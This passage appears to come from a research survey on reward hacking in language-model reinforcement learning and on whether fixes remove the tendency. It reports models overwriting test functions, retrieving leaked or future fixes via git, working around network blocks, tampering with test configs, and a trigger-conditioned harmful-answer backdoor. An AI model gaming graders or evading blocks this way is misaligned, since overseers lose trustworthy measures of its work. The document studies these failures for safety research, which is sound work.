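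It is equally unclear whether training without the exploit removed the tendency or just never brought it out. In the December results, the hacking rate was about 0% for both that model and the untrained one, so rounding hides whether the starting rate of 0.09% rose, fell or stayed the same. There is little reason to expect that it fell much. A secure grader scores an answer that also defines a test function on its solution, like any other answer, so the override carries no penalty. Without the phrase in the prompt, the model would also have had fewer occasions to try the override.

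The choice of exploit matters too. The researchers tried two other loopholes, in which the prompt included the test function's code and the model could alter it. They settled on the overwriting loophole partly because the untrained model hardly ever used it. With the alternatives, both the untrained model and the model trained without an exploit hacked at a noticeable rate. The latent-prior account predicts this, but the evidence is weak because some answers merely left out the test function, and the researchers found it hard to tell whether the model had done so deliberately.

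An available exploit does not always lead to hacking either. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI describes building about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group found it harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning, and suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. The number of exploit types may help explain this. In the test-overwriting study, every problem had the same flaw, so each rewarded hack reinforced the same trick. With 26 types, rewards for hacking are spread over many tricks, and each may be rewarded too rarely to become common.

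### When the fix is one change among several

Developers of large models seldom train a matching copy without the fix, because a full run is expensive. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report for a family of open models, is a detailed account of what they do instead. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of the two models. In early experiments, agents that were supposed to repair a bug in an old copy of a project would look for the published repair. Asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, for example, one agent installed a newer release and read the corrected code. Xiaomi responded with a long list of changes:

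- It added examples to the training data before reinforcement learning. In each one, the model reconsiders a step that led to hacking, revises it and continues from the task description.
- It deleted build logs, grader outputs, leftover patches and compiled files from the environments, cleaned caches, and removed any Git history later than the starting point of the task. (Git is the software that records a project's successive versions.)
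- It cut the environments off from the network.
- It instructed the agents not to retrieve existing solutions.
- It had a "hack agent" search the environments for remaining leaks, fixed what the agent found and repeated the process until the agent found no successful exploit in any of them.
- It audited the agents' work during training, and a grading model set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero.

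With these changes in place, the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. This is a good result for Xiaomi, but it is hard to credit to any one change. The added examples act on the model's prior propensity to hack, zeroing the reward acts on the incentive, and cleaning the environments removes both the opportunity to hack and the reward for it. If the rate was below 2% from the first step, the final run contains no drop to explain, and the early experiments differ from it in too many ways to serve as a control. The missing comparison is a run in the same cleaned environments that starts from a model trained without the added examples. If hacking attempts stayed rare there too, the examples would have contributed little.

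Xiaomi did run one comparison that left out only the grading model. When it trained the smaller model on coding tasks without this grader, separate audits found that the agents increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation checks and changed configuration files to suit the evaluation. With the grader, the agents tended to write smaller and more precise patches. But the grader also ranked correct solutions by quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving hacks zero reward. The accompanying measurements cover pass rates and the length of the agents' work, not hacking rates.

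In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on several kinds of programming and office work at once. In one of their environments, CodeWorld, an agent must add a feature to a project from a written specification. During one early run, 12.33% of CodeWorld trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) involved hacking, as did 42.84% of the trajectories that earned reward. If all the hacked trajectories earned reward, then about 29% of trajectories were rewarded, and about 16% earned reward without hacking.

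The agents had found copies of the reference solution in build folders, package archives and caches. On a related set of bug-fixing tasks, one used `git show` to retrieve the official fix. The researchers removed the revealing Git history, the build artifacts, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel source directories. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring to prevent tampering. They did not report a hacking rate after these changes, so there is no before-and-after comparison. To identify the cause, they would also need to train the same starting checkpoint in the old and new environments and count hacking attempts in both.

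Another repair in the same project shows how hard it can be to judge a fix by resuming the run. In an office-assistant environment, an overly lenient language-model grader gave full reward to a trajectory in which the software had rejected 90 malformed tool calls. Performance collapsed at step 97. Zhang and colleagues went back to step 70, added a penalty for formatting errors and resumed, but training degraded again at step 146. They returned to step 130 with tighter length limits, and performance collapsed at step 187. They then resumed from step 170 and ended any trajectory at its first malformed call, with zero reward. Training remained stable through step 270.

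The last repair appears to have worked, but 100 steps without trouble are only moderately reassuring, because the first repair held for 76 steps before the trouble returned. The final run also kept the earlier safeguards and started from a model that had already trained under them, so the sequence does not show whether the last rule would have worked alone.

Comparisons between generations of models are harder to interpret because a developer may change the pretraining data, the fine-tuning and the graders all at once. Gui (2026) concludes in *Coding or Cheating?* that Anthropic has resolved an earlier problem in which Claude models looked up future versions of the code they were meant to repair. The evidence is that Claude Opus 4.8 made almost no suspicious moves on 20 difficult repository tasks, each attempted three times. The only flagged behaviour was a search of installed packages during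 a build-system repair, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. It is unclear from these runs which change in Claude's training was responsible, or whether the model had lost the tendency.

Another test of the same model was less reassuring. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had an auditor model examine 731 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 Max and found cases in which the agent had retrieved the known answer. Gui had blocked network access and removed future versions from the Git history. A model that retrieves answers when it can and otherwise does the work would behave well in Gui's environment and badly in Cursor's. Different tasks, prompts and effort settings could also explain the contrast. To credit better training environments for a lower hacking rate, a developer would at least need to compare the old and new models in the same environment, with a working exploit, and then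 compare versions of the new model trained with and without the fixes.

### Counting successes instead of attempts

Closing an exploit brings successes to zero by definition, so only the attempt rate can show whether a model has stopped trying. Attempt and success rates can be very different. Rogero cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, where the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the encrypted answers. Anthropic documented eighteen attempts to recover answer keys, two of which succeeded. Rogero also cites METR's finding that the same model attempted to hack in about 80% of its tries at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark.

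Gui's experiment is useful here because it was designed so that no model could succeed. Gui gave nine models the same tools in an environment with no later versions of the code and no internet access. Most of the models still searched for the answer. On the ten tasks drawn from the video software ffmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one flagged move on nine, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash did so on four. Kimi K2.7 made only the package search that Gui treats as innocent. Typically, an agent made an honest attempt and stalled, then looked for later commits in the Git history, searched Git's internal storage for deleted ones, and finally scanned the rest of the disk.

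These results don't contradict Xiaomi's figure of less than 2%. Xiaomi's grader set a reward to zero when it could confirm that a solution depended on an outside or leaked answer. It would not flag an agent that searched the Git storage, found nothing and then wrote its own patch. Xiaomi's figure is therefore closer to a rate of successful hacks, while Gui counted attempts. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke hacking and counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of three runs, which gives a higher figure than a rate per run.

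Attempts are harder to define than successes. An agent that lists all the branches of a repository or checks which packages are installed may be doing ordinary engineering or starting to search for the answer. Gui counted routine browsing of the project history as honest but treated a sweep of the whole disk as the most serious kind of attempt, even though the agent might only be looking for a library. A stricter definition would lower the attempt rates. The test-overwriting study mostly avoids this problem because an attempt leaves a clear trace, a new definition of the function named in the prompt.

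Gui interprets the attempts as a shortcut the models learned in earlier training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible and fits the incentive account, since a model rewarded for looking up fixes would keep looking after the leaks were gone. But Gui did not vary the models' training, and a model that had read a lot of text by programmers might also try `git log` when stuck.

### Detectors that know only the old exploit

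Counting attempts doesn't help if a model switches to an exploit that the detector often misses. Suppose a model uses a known exploit in 10% of its answers, and the developer's detector catches every case. After the developer removes that exploit, the model uses a new one in 8% of its answers, and the detector catches a quarter of them. The measured rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the true rate falls only to 8%.

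When Alibaba's Qwen team trained its coding models, it removed links to the online repository, along with branches and tags, to stop agents from reading future fixes. Later in training, agents tried to reconnect to GitHub or download the history by other means, which Rogero describes as an attempt to work around the block. The team noticed, but a detector that searched only for the original commands would have missed these attempts, and the block would have seemed to work.

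Xiaomi's hack agent was a sensible precaution against this, and it found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training. Each round of cleaning exposed further weaknesses, which is a reason to distrust a report that mentions only one round. Even when an agent finds nothing more, the environment may still have flaws. Gui cites a post by the evaluation company Vals AI titled *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*. If the title is accurate and refers to the environments Xiaomi trained on after cleaning, then the hack agent missed many flaws, and the 2% figure may not account for them.

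The same blind spot could affect the comparison group in a controlled experiment. In the December version of the test-overwriting study, the researchers noted that a model trained without the exploit might have been trying to override an evaluation function all along. Its prompts did not name one, so the model could have guessed any number of names, and the researchers had no practical way to search for them all. Such a hidden tendency would make the model look less prone to overriding the function than it was.

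One remedy is to check whether rewarded answers are correct instead of searching for particular tricks. In the test-overwriting study, the researchers ran every answer against the real tests, which exposed wrong answers that had earned full reward, whatever trick had produced them. After a fix, a developer could likewise rescore a sample of rewarded answers with stronger tests that the training environment never uses. Some of the failures would be honest mistakes that the weaker tests had missed, and a person or another model would have to separate these from exploits.

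Rescoring doesn't catch leaked answers, though, because an agent that copies the official repair submits correct code, which passes any test the official repair would pass. The developer has to read the record of the agent's work, or have a model read it, and decide whether the agent found the solution or worked it out. The definition of an attempt matters most in that judgment, which can change a score considerably. In Cursor's analysis of how answers leak into coding benchmarks, the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A developer relying on tests alone would have counted the higher score as real ability.

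## Tests of whether a fixed model still has the tendency

Counting hacking attempts after a fix can't show whether a model has lost the tendency or only lacks an opportunity. A re-exposure test checks this more directly by giving the model a working exploit again.

### How a re-exposure test works

A researcher first trains a model in repaired environments, then moves it to one with a working exploit and runs one of two tests. In an evaluation-only test, the researcher freezes the weights, gives the model a large set of tasks, and counts its attempts to use the exploit. The model isn't trained on these tasks, so the count reflects its existing tendency. In a relearning test, the researcher resumes reinforcement learning with the exploit open and rewarded, and records how many steps pass before hacking reaches a stated level, such as half of all answers. The evaluation should come first, because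 even a few rewarded updates can change the behavior.

Neither result means much without something to compare it with. A model that returns to hacking in 43 steps has done so quickly only if similar models with other histories take longer. The test therefore needs three arms:

- the untouched starting policy
- a copy that trained only in clean environments, so it never earned reward for a hack
- a copy that trained with the exploit open, learned to hack, and then kept training after the developer patched the exploit

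The untouched, clean-trained and patched models all get the same exploit, prompts, reward and learning rate. Comparing the clean-trained model with the untouched one shows whether ordinary training in repaired environments changed the tendency. Comparing the patched model with the clean-trained one shows how the earlier reward for hacking still affects the patched model.

Comparing the patched model only with the untouched one can mislead, because the patched model has also had more practice at the task, which can change how quickly it relearns to hack. It will relearn more slowly if it now solves more problems honestly and so gains less from hacking, but it may relearn faster if its code runs more reliably and its hacks succeed more often. The clean-trained model has had similar practice, so including it helps separate these effects from leftover hacking.

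Under the linear log-odds model from earlier, with $kD = 0.08$ per step, a patched model that still hacks in 3% of its answers starts at log-odds of $\ln(0.03/0.97) = -3.48$ and reaches a 50% hack rate after $3.48/0.08$, or about 43 steps. The attempt rates in the table are illustrative.

| Arm | Attempt rate at re-exposure | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched starting model | 0.09% | 88 |
| Clean-trained, if clean training left attempts alone | 0.09% | 88 |
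| Clean-trained, if clean training penalised attempts | 0.01% | 115 |
| Hacked, then patched | 3% | 43 |

The patched model returns in about half the time because its weights still hold some of what it learned from the earlier reward. That isn't evidence of a pretrained disposition, since the 3% is mostly left over from a habit that reward built up.

Only the current attempt rate matters in this equation, so if a real model returns to hacking faster than that rate predicts, something outside the equation is causing it. For example, the model may have kept a more effective version of the exploit, or the reward advantage of hacking may have grown.

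### A model that hacked, stopped and hacked again

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran a relearning test on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open programming model from Alibaba. They trained it on competition problems with an incomplete set of tests, which it could exploit by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting the program early, or adding a configuration file that interferes with the testing tool. They counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests and below 0.1 on a complete set not used in training.

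Hacking reached a sustained 25% after about 164 steps. At about step 180, with hacking at 40%, the researchers copied the model and switched the copy's reward to the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, about 7.5 times faster than the first time.

Whether the leftover 3% explains all of this speed-up depends on the growth law. If the log-odds rise in a straight line, going from 3% to 25% in 22 steps takes a slope of about 0.11 per step. At that slope, a 164-step climb to 25% would have to start from about seven hacks per billion answers, a rate so low that the model would almost certainly never have sampled one. The patched model would then have relearned faster than its attempt rate can explain. Under the plain softmax gradient, the same two times fit a starting rate of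 about 0.4%, which is ordinary, and the leftover 3% accounts for the whole speed-up. Both calculations assume that the reward advantage was the same both times, which is doubtful because the model's honest solve rate rose and then collapsed during the first run.

The 3% may also be too high, since some of these answers may be genuine mistakes that the incomplete tests missed. If so, the leftover attempts explain less of the speed-up. Beigi and colleagues did not re-expose a copy that had trained only on the complete tests, so they can't rule out that 80 more steps of ordinary programming practice would have made any model quicker to hack.

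They also measured what the model knew about hacking. At each checkpoint they showed it a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. When they switched the reward, the model answered all three questions well for about 74% of the hacks. During the 80 steps of honest reward, this figure stayed at about 73% while hacking fell to 3%. In another copy given random rewards, it dropped to about 15%, the level of an honest model. Beigi and colleagues conclude that honest reward suppresses use of the exploit but leaves the capability in place. That seems right for the capability, but the questions don't measure the tendency, because a security engineer could explain every one of these hacks without being inclined to use them.

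Other copies of the model continued training with two of the three exploits closed. Within 60 steps, each had moved to the exploit that was still open, with hack rates between 49% and 61%. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes something similar in simulations where repeated patches represent a society closing loopholes. Over 100 rounds, later outputs often kept the same exploit in a form that complied with the wording of the patch. A re-exposure test therefore has to look for other exploits and modified versions of the original, as well as the original itself.

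### The rebound in two small models

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested models trained only in a clean environment, though without any rewarded relearning. They trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on LeetCode problems using the `run_tests()` loophole and the same points as the test-overwriting study. When models trained without the loophole got access to it at test time, Phi hacked in 2.5% of answers and Llama in 1.9%. After training with the loophole open, the rates were 99.9% and 78.9%.

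In the runs with the loophole open, a large fraction of answers tried to rewrite the test function from the first step, before reward could have taught the models anything. The low rates therefore probably don't mean that the models had little tendency to hack in the first place. If the 2.5% and 1.9% include failed attempts, clean training removed most of a strong starting tendency, which counts against the view that a fix leaves it in place. If they count only successful hacks, they could leave out many failed attempts. Counting attempts by the untouched and clean-trained models on the same prompts would show which is the case.

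The "rebound" in the title happened while the loophole stayed open throughout, not after a fix. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often replaced the tests but still failed because their own solutions could not pass the new tests. They then mostly turned to honest work. From about step 25 they went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that checked nothing, and hacking became dominant. Wu and Tang saw this sequence in all five runs of each model.

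The models appear to return to hacking because they earn too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi kept solving tasks honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could count toward each update, with limits from 50 down to 10, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. The toy model's reward advantage would predict this. Failed hacks earn almost nothing, so attempts fall, but once a version of the hack works, its advantage is largest where honest solutions are rarest.

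The result supports the mixed view, because the models tried to replace the tests before they were rewarded for it, and the reward determined which version spread. Wu and Tang chose models from late 2024 because reinforcement learning against automatic graders was not yet a standard part of such models' training, so an earlier round of rewarded hacking is an unlikely source of the early attempts. The attempts could have come from pretraining or instruction tuning.

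They also looked inside the models for a "shortcut" direction, a pattern of internal activity that separates sentences about gaming a measure from sentences about meeting its purpose. The direction was almost identical in the original models, the clean-trained ones and the ones that hacked, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. So the concept was present before reinforcement learning and remained after both kinds of training. But a model's ability to represent a shortcut is weak evidence of how often it will take one, since nearly the same direction was present in models that hacked 2.5% and 99.9% of the time.

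### Teaching the rule before offering the exploit

If the tendency to hack predates the reward, a developer might try to train it away before reinforcement learning begins. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried this by using character training on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They wrote a constitution, a short document of rules, including never to game an evaluation. They trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another AI model judged whether answers complied.

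Two character-trained versions of gpt-oss-20b went on to the hacking experiment, along with the original model. One version's constitution told it to follow the rules because the constitution assigns them, and the other's justified the rules by their benefit to America. All three models trained for 50 steps in coding environments with working exploits. The environments came from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, 2026), which found that two larger models reliably learned to hack in them.

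Khursheed and colleagues measured hacking with two sets of tasks. ImpossibleBench changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the task. No correct solution can pass, so any model that passes has cheated, and nobody has to judge its intent. The prompt also tells the model to stop and report such tests. School of Reward Hacks has 1,073 tasks, most of them writing tasks. Each prompt describes an exploitable way of grading the answer, such as counting grateful phrases in a thank-you note, and an AI judge decides whether the answer games the measure.

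On the ImpossibleBench tasks drawn from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems, gpt-oss-20b went from hacking 3% of the time to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack, reaching 52% with the assigned rules and 13% with the American justification. Khursheed and colleagues report that this gap is no larger than the variation between repeat runs, so it does not show that the justification helped. There were only two usable runs of the assigned-rules model and three of the American-justification model. Adding questions about the constitution to the training, as about a quarter of the sampled text, did not reduce hacking on ImpossibleBench.

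As a control, Khursheed and colleagues trained copies of the two character-trained models for 50 steps on bug-fixing tasks with protected tests. These clean-trained copies then hacked on 0.5% (assigned rules) and 6.4% (American justification) of the same impossible tasks, so 50 steps of coding practice did not by itself produce much hacking. The researchers ran this control once per model and did not go on to reward the clean-trained copies for hacking.

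This is only partial evidence that reward overcomes a low prior. On the harder ImpossibleBench tasks drawn from SWE-bench, the character-trained models hacked about as often as the original model before the exploitable training. Character training had not lowered their tendency to hack in that kind of work, so there was little for the reward to overcome. It did lower hacking on School of Reward Hacks, and some of that effect lasted: after training in the exploitable environments, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. However, those tasks look nothing like the coding environments, so the reward's effect may not have carried over to them. A fairer test would first lower the tendency to hack in coding, confirm that it is lower, and then reward hacking.

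In a separate experiment from the same study, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of them and the character-trained models to 60%, though the rates were about the same by 120 steps. The slower learning did not depend on a rule against harm, since a model whose constitution had no such rule reached 59%. A slow return to hacking could likewise be a side effect of other training, so a researcher can't attribute it to a lost tendency without a control model that had similar training.

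### How long an evaluation has to run

A short evaluation can miss a tendency that shows up later in a session, even without any learning. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text games with planted exploits, such as a file containing the answer, and software that records whenever a model uses one. In one experiment, models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row with the record of earlier games in view. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 such sessions. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this setup.

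Models often played several games before their first hack. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again in later games. Testing one game per session would therefore have revealed far less hacking than testing ten.

Roth and colleagues call the behavior "addictive", but the weights did not change between games, so reward did not reinforce anything in the sense used here. The model had the location of the answer file in its context, which makes a second hack easier than the first. Sessions with one hack are also more likely to be ones in which the model was already prone to hack. Placing a record of an earlier hack into randomly chosen sessions would help separate these two explanations.

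All three arms of a re-exposure test should therefore use sessions of the same length, long enough for the model to come across the exploit. If the patched model gets ten-game sessions and the untouched model gets single games, the patched model will look more prone to hacking for reasons unrelated to its training history.

### Abilities and behaviors hidden on purpose

A model can have a behavior that ordinary tests don't reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Without the password, the models would have appeared bad at programming or mathematics.

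On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When good demonstrations were unavailable, reinforcement learning also often worked, provided that the weaker examples used to start it were good enough. Training on some problems also restored performance on others, sometimes including those locked with a different password.

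The better-known example, also from 2024, is the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues, models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then pursued a harmful aim. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior to train against it. In some cases the adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer than it was.

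Both results show only that such hidden behavior is possible, since the researchers deliberately installed it through fine-tuning. More recent work suggests that reinforcement learning can produce something similar. In another of their experiments, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests only when the user first claimed to be one of its graders. Before training, the model answered none of the test requests harmfully. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests that opened with the claim and under 1% of those that didn't. Partway through, it also gave harmful answers to as many as a third of the requests without the claim, but further training removed this, so the behavior was better hidden at the end. The reward scheme was deliberately artificial, since it penalised harmful answers whenever the claim was missing, but a patch that covers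 some environments and not others has a similar structure.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that, in several cases, exploits were more persistent when a model learned them through reinforcement learning than when it learned them by fine-tuning on another model's outputs. If that holds generally, studies that use fine-tuning to instill hacking will tend to understate how much of the tendency remains after a patch.

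### When hacking returns, and when it doesn't

When a hack returns under new reward, it is always possible that the model learned it afresh. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem because they had hidden the ability themselves and knew it was there. They note that with ordinary models it is often unclear whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or teaches it again. For reward hacking, the best way to address this problem is to compare the patched model with the clean-trained one. If both take equally long to start hacking, there is no sign that the old reward had a lasting effect.

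A researcher could also run a transfer check on a model that once used two exploits, both since patched. The researcher reopens and rewards only one, then freezes the weights and tests whether the model uses the other. If it does, and a clean-trained model given the same reward does not, the patched model has probably kept something more general than a single trick. The test would not show whether that came from pretraining or from the earlier reward.

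If hacking doesn't return, the result covers only the conditions the researcher tried. On the full benchmark by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 never opened a planted answer file but exploited bugs in the games' code in 28% of sessions. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the rates were 0% and 36%. A test that used only planted answer files would have found no hacking in either model. The wording of the prompt and the length of the task can matter as much as the type of exploit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), hacking nearly vanished once the researchers removed a prompt sentence they had used in training, and in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), it rose on longer chains of steps. A careful test would vary all three before concluding that the tendency is gone.

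A relearning test can also fail to bring hacking back because the model never happens to try it. Suppose a model attempts the exploit once in 100,000 answers on average, and the test runs for 200 steps with 256 answers each, or 51,200 answers. The chance that the model never attempts the exploit is about 60%, so a single run in which hacking does not return is weak evidence that the tendency is gone.

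## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

Re-exposure tests take a lot of compute because every arm needs its own training run. Researchers can look for a pretrained disposition with less compute by comparing finished models that share their pretraining. If the tendency to hack comes from pretraining, a model with the same pretraining but no reinforcement learning should have it too. The researcher gives both models the same tasks with the same exploits and counts how often each model tries to use them.

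If the models with and without reinforcement learning hack about equally often, the tendency probably came before the reward. If only the model with reinforcement learning hacks, the reward looks like the cause, but this inference is weaker. The model without it may attempt the exploit too rarely for the test to detect, and those rare attempts may be enough for training to reinforce.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

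Kunvar Thaman, an independent researcher, built the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* partly to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. It covers thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model has 15 minutes per task and works in a sandbox with a command line, a Python interpreter and file access, but no internet. The instructions don't mention evaluation or monitoring.

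The tasks fall into four families of six steps each: processing data and training a small model on it, tracing a fault through service logs, speeding up a slow program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. A model does the steps individually or in chains of up to seven, where later steps need files from earlier ones. Every task has an honest solution, unlike those in ImpossibleBench. In one log task, the honest way to get a list of identifiers takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two calls to list the folder, find a metadata file that already contained the answers, and copy them.

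Thaman scores correctness and cheating separately. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the right result and marks the work pass or fail. Thaman also applies fixed rules to the log of commands and file accesses to detect six kinds of exploit, such as editing the evaluation code or fabricating intermediate files to skip work. The o3 run passed and also counted as an exploit. Because the rules flag the behaviour whether or not it earned credit, the exploit rate approximates how often models attempt exploits. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no misses.

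The sample is small. Each model attempted 10 task instances per family, or 40 in all, plus 35 chains.

### The DeepSeek siblings

DeepSeek-V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining. Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on supervised fine-tuning, while DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

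The published 95% confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, are about what 2 and 38 exploits in 275 observations would give. Counting every step separately gives 275 observations, from 40 instances of six steps plus the 35 chains. But steps built from one instance may share the same flaw, so they are not fully independent. The most cautious approach treats each instance as a single observation. R1-Zero's rate then corresponds to about 6 exploits in 40, with an interval of roughly 6% to 30%, and V3's to none in 40, with an interval of 0% to 9%. If both models hacked at the same rate, a split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the gap is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

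V3's exploit rates for individual task families are harder to explain. They range from 0.4% to 0.8%, but a single exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7%. Either Thaman ran more tasks than the paper describes or the rates were not calculated directly from raw counts, so the agreement across all four families adds less support than it seems to.

Thaman warns that the two models differ in their whole post-training (everything the developer does after pretraining), so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The benchmark also leaves out the most useful model, the pretrained base from which DeepSeek made both. V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, but these rates don't show how often the base model would. If the base rate is 10%, V3's fine-tuning suppressed a tendency that pretraining had created, and reinforcement learning added only about four percentage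 points in R1-Zero. If it is 0.1%, reinforcement learning produced nearly all of R1-Zero's hacking.

R1-Zero is also only one example of what reinforcement learning can do to a base model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes five versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with different objectives. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 10.3% for the version trained on following instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. Unsafe answers are not reward hacking, but if hacking rates varied as much, comparing one base model with one trained version would be a poor guide to the effects of reinforcement learning in general.

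### Pairs from other developers

Thaman found a difference in the same direction for every developer in the benchmark. The table gives one pair of models per developer, and the lower row of each pair shows the model that Thaman judged to rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
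| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |

Thaman calls these pairs correlational. The Anthropic pair is the weakest, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the older model. In order of release, Anthropic's rates go from 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then to zero, so something in the later training kept hacking down. With closed models, outsiders can't separate the effect of post-training from other differences between models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore uses only open models in its main tests, since no developer in the closed group offers the matching base model.

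Open models allow a somewhat better test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs in which the developer trained the second model from the first. The eight test settings included a customer-service job in which the model could withhold a feedback link from angry customers, and programming problems with one wrong test. In all four pairs, the second model gamed its instructions more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%.

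These increases are much smaller than the 23-fold gap between V3 and R1-Zero. The increase from V3 to R1, a related model that DeepSeek also trained with reinforcement learning, was 56%, so V3 gamed at about 64% of R1's rate. Across the four pairs, the earlier model's rate was between 37% and 76% of the later one's. The tasks probably explain much of the difference from Thaman's result. Some of the eight settings require almost no skill to exploit, such as a multiple-choice question where the prompt reveals which wrong answer will score best. The average increase was 301% on the programming settings and 43% on the others.

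Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate of reward hacking, which fits their data. They could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits, as the incentive account requires, or had taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. In their control runs, Khursheed and colleagues used coding tasks that they had not made exploitable. Hacking on the harder impossible tasks fell below its starting rate in both models, while on School of Reward Hacks one model's rate rose from 23% to 30%. The rate of hacking can therefore rise or fall after training even when nobody has set out to reward it.

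### Hardened environments and harder tasks

Thaman also ran the models in a hardened version of the benchmark, which protects the grader's files, removes stray metadata, randomises intermediate outputs and verifies each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 6.5% baseline is higher than the 4.6% average of the thirteen models' overall rates, so it presumably reflects a different mix of runs.

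No model's weights changed, just as none changed when Scale AI blocked the benchmark site, so the drop is not evidence that any model became less inclined to hack. Each of the four changes reduced hacking by between 20% and 41.5% when Thaman applied it alone. Those reductions add up to 131%, so they can't be shares of the total reduction.

The harder variants keep the exploits but make the honest work longer, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all thirteen models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had never hacked on the standard tasks, reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Thaman notes that increases this small are not statistically significant for a single model, and bases the claim on the pattern across all thirteen.

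Thaman suggests that post-training suppresses hacking only while honest work remains manageable. That seems plausible, although the harder variants also contain more decoy files, which may give models more opportunities to hack. On those variants, V3's hacking rate rises from 0.6% to 3.9%, and the gap between the siblings shrinks from 23-fold to about sixfold. Under either explanation, V3 had a tendency to hack that the standard tasks barely revealed, so its 0.6% rate partly reflected the choice of tasks.

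### What a count of zero rules out

Suppose a researcher samples a model without reinforcement learning $n$ times and sees no hacks. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives an upper bound on the rate:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 samples, the bound is about 0.3%. A rate well below that could still produce hacks during training, because the 200-step run in the previous section's example would draw 51,200 samples. If the model hacks once in 10,000 answers and that rate stays constant, the run will contain about five hacks, but the test of 1,000 samples would miss the behaviour about nine times out of ten.

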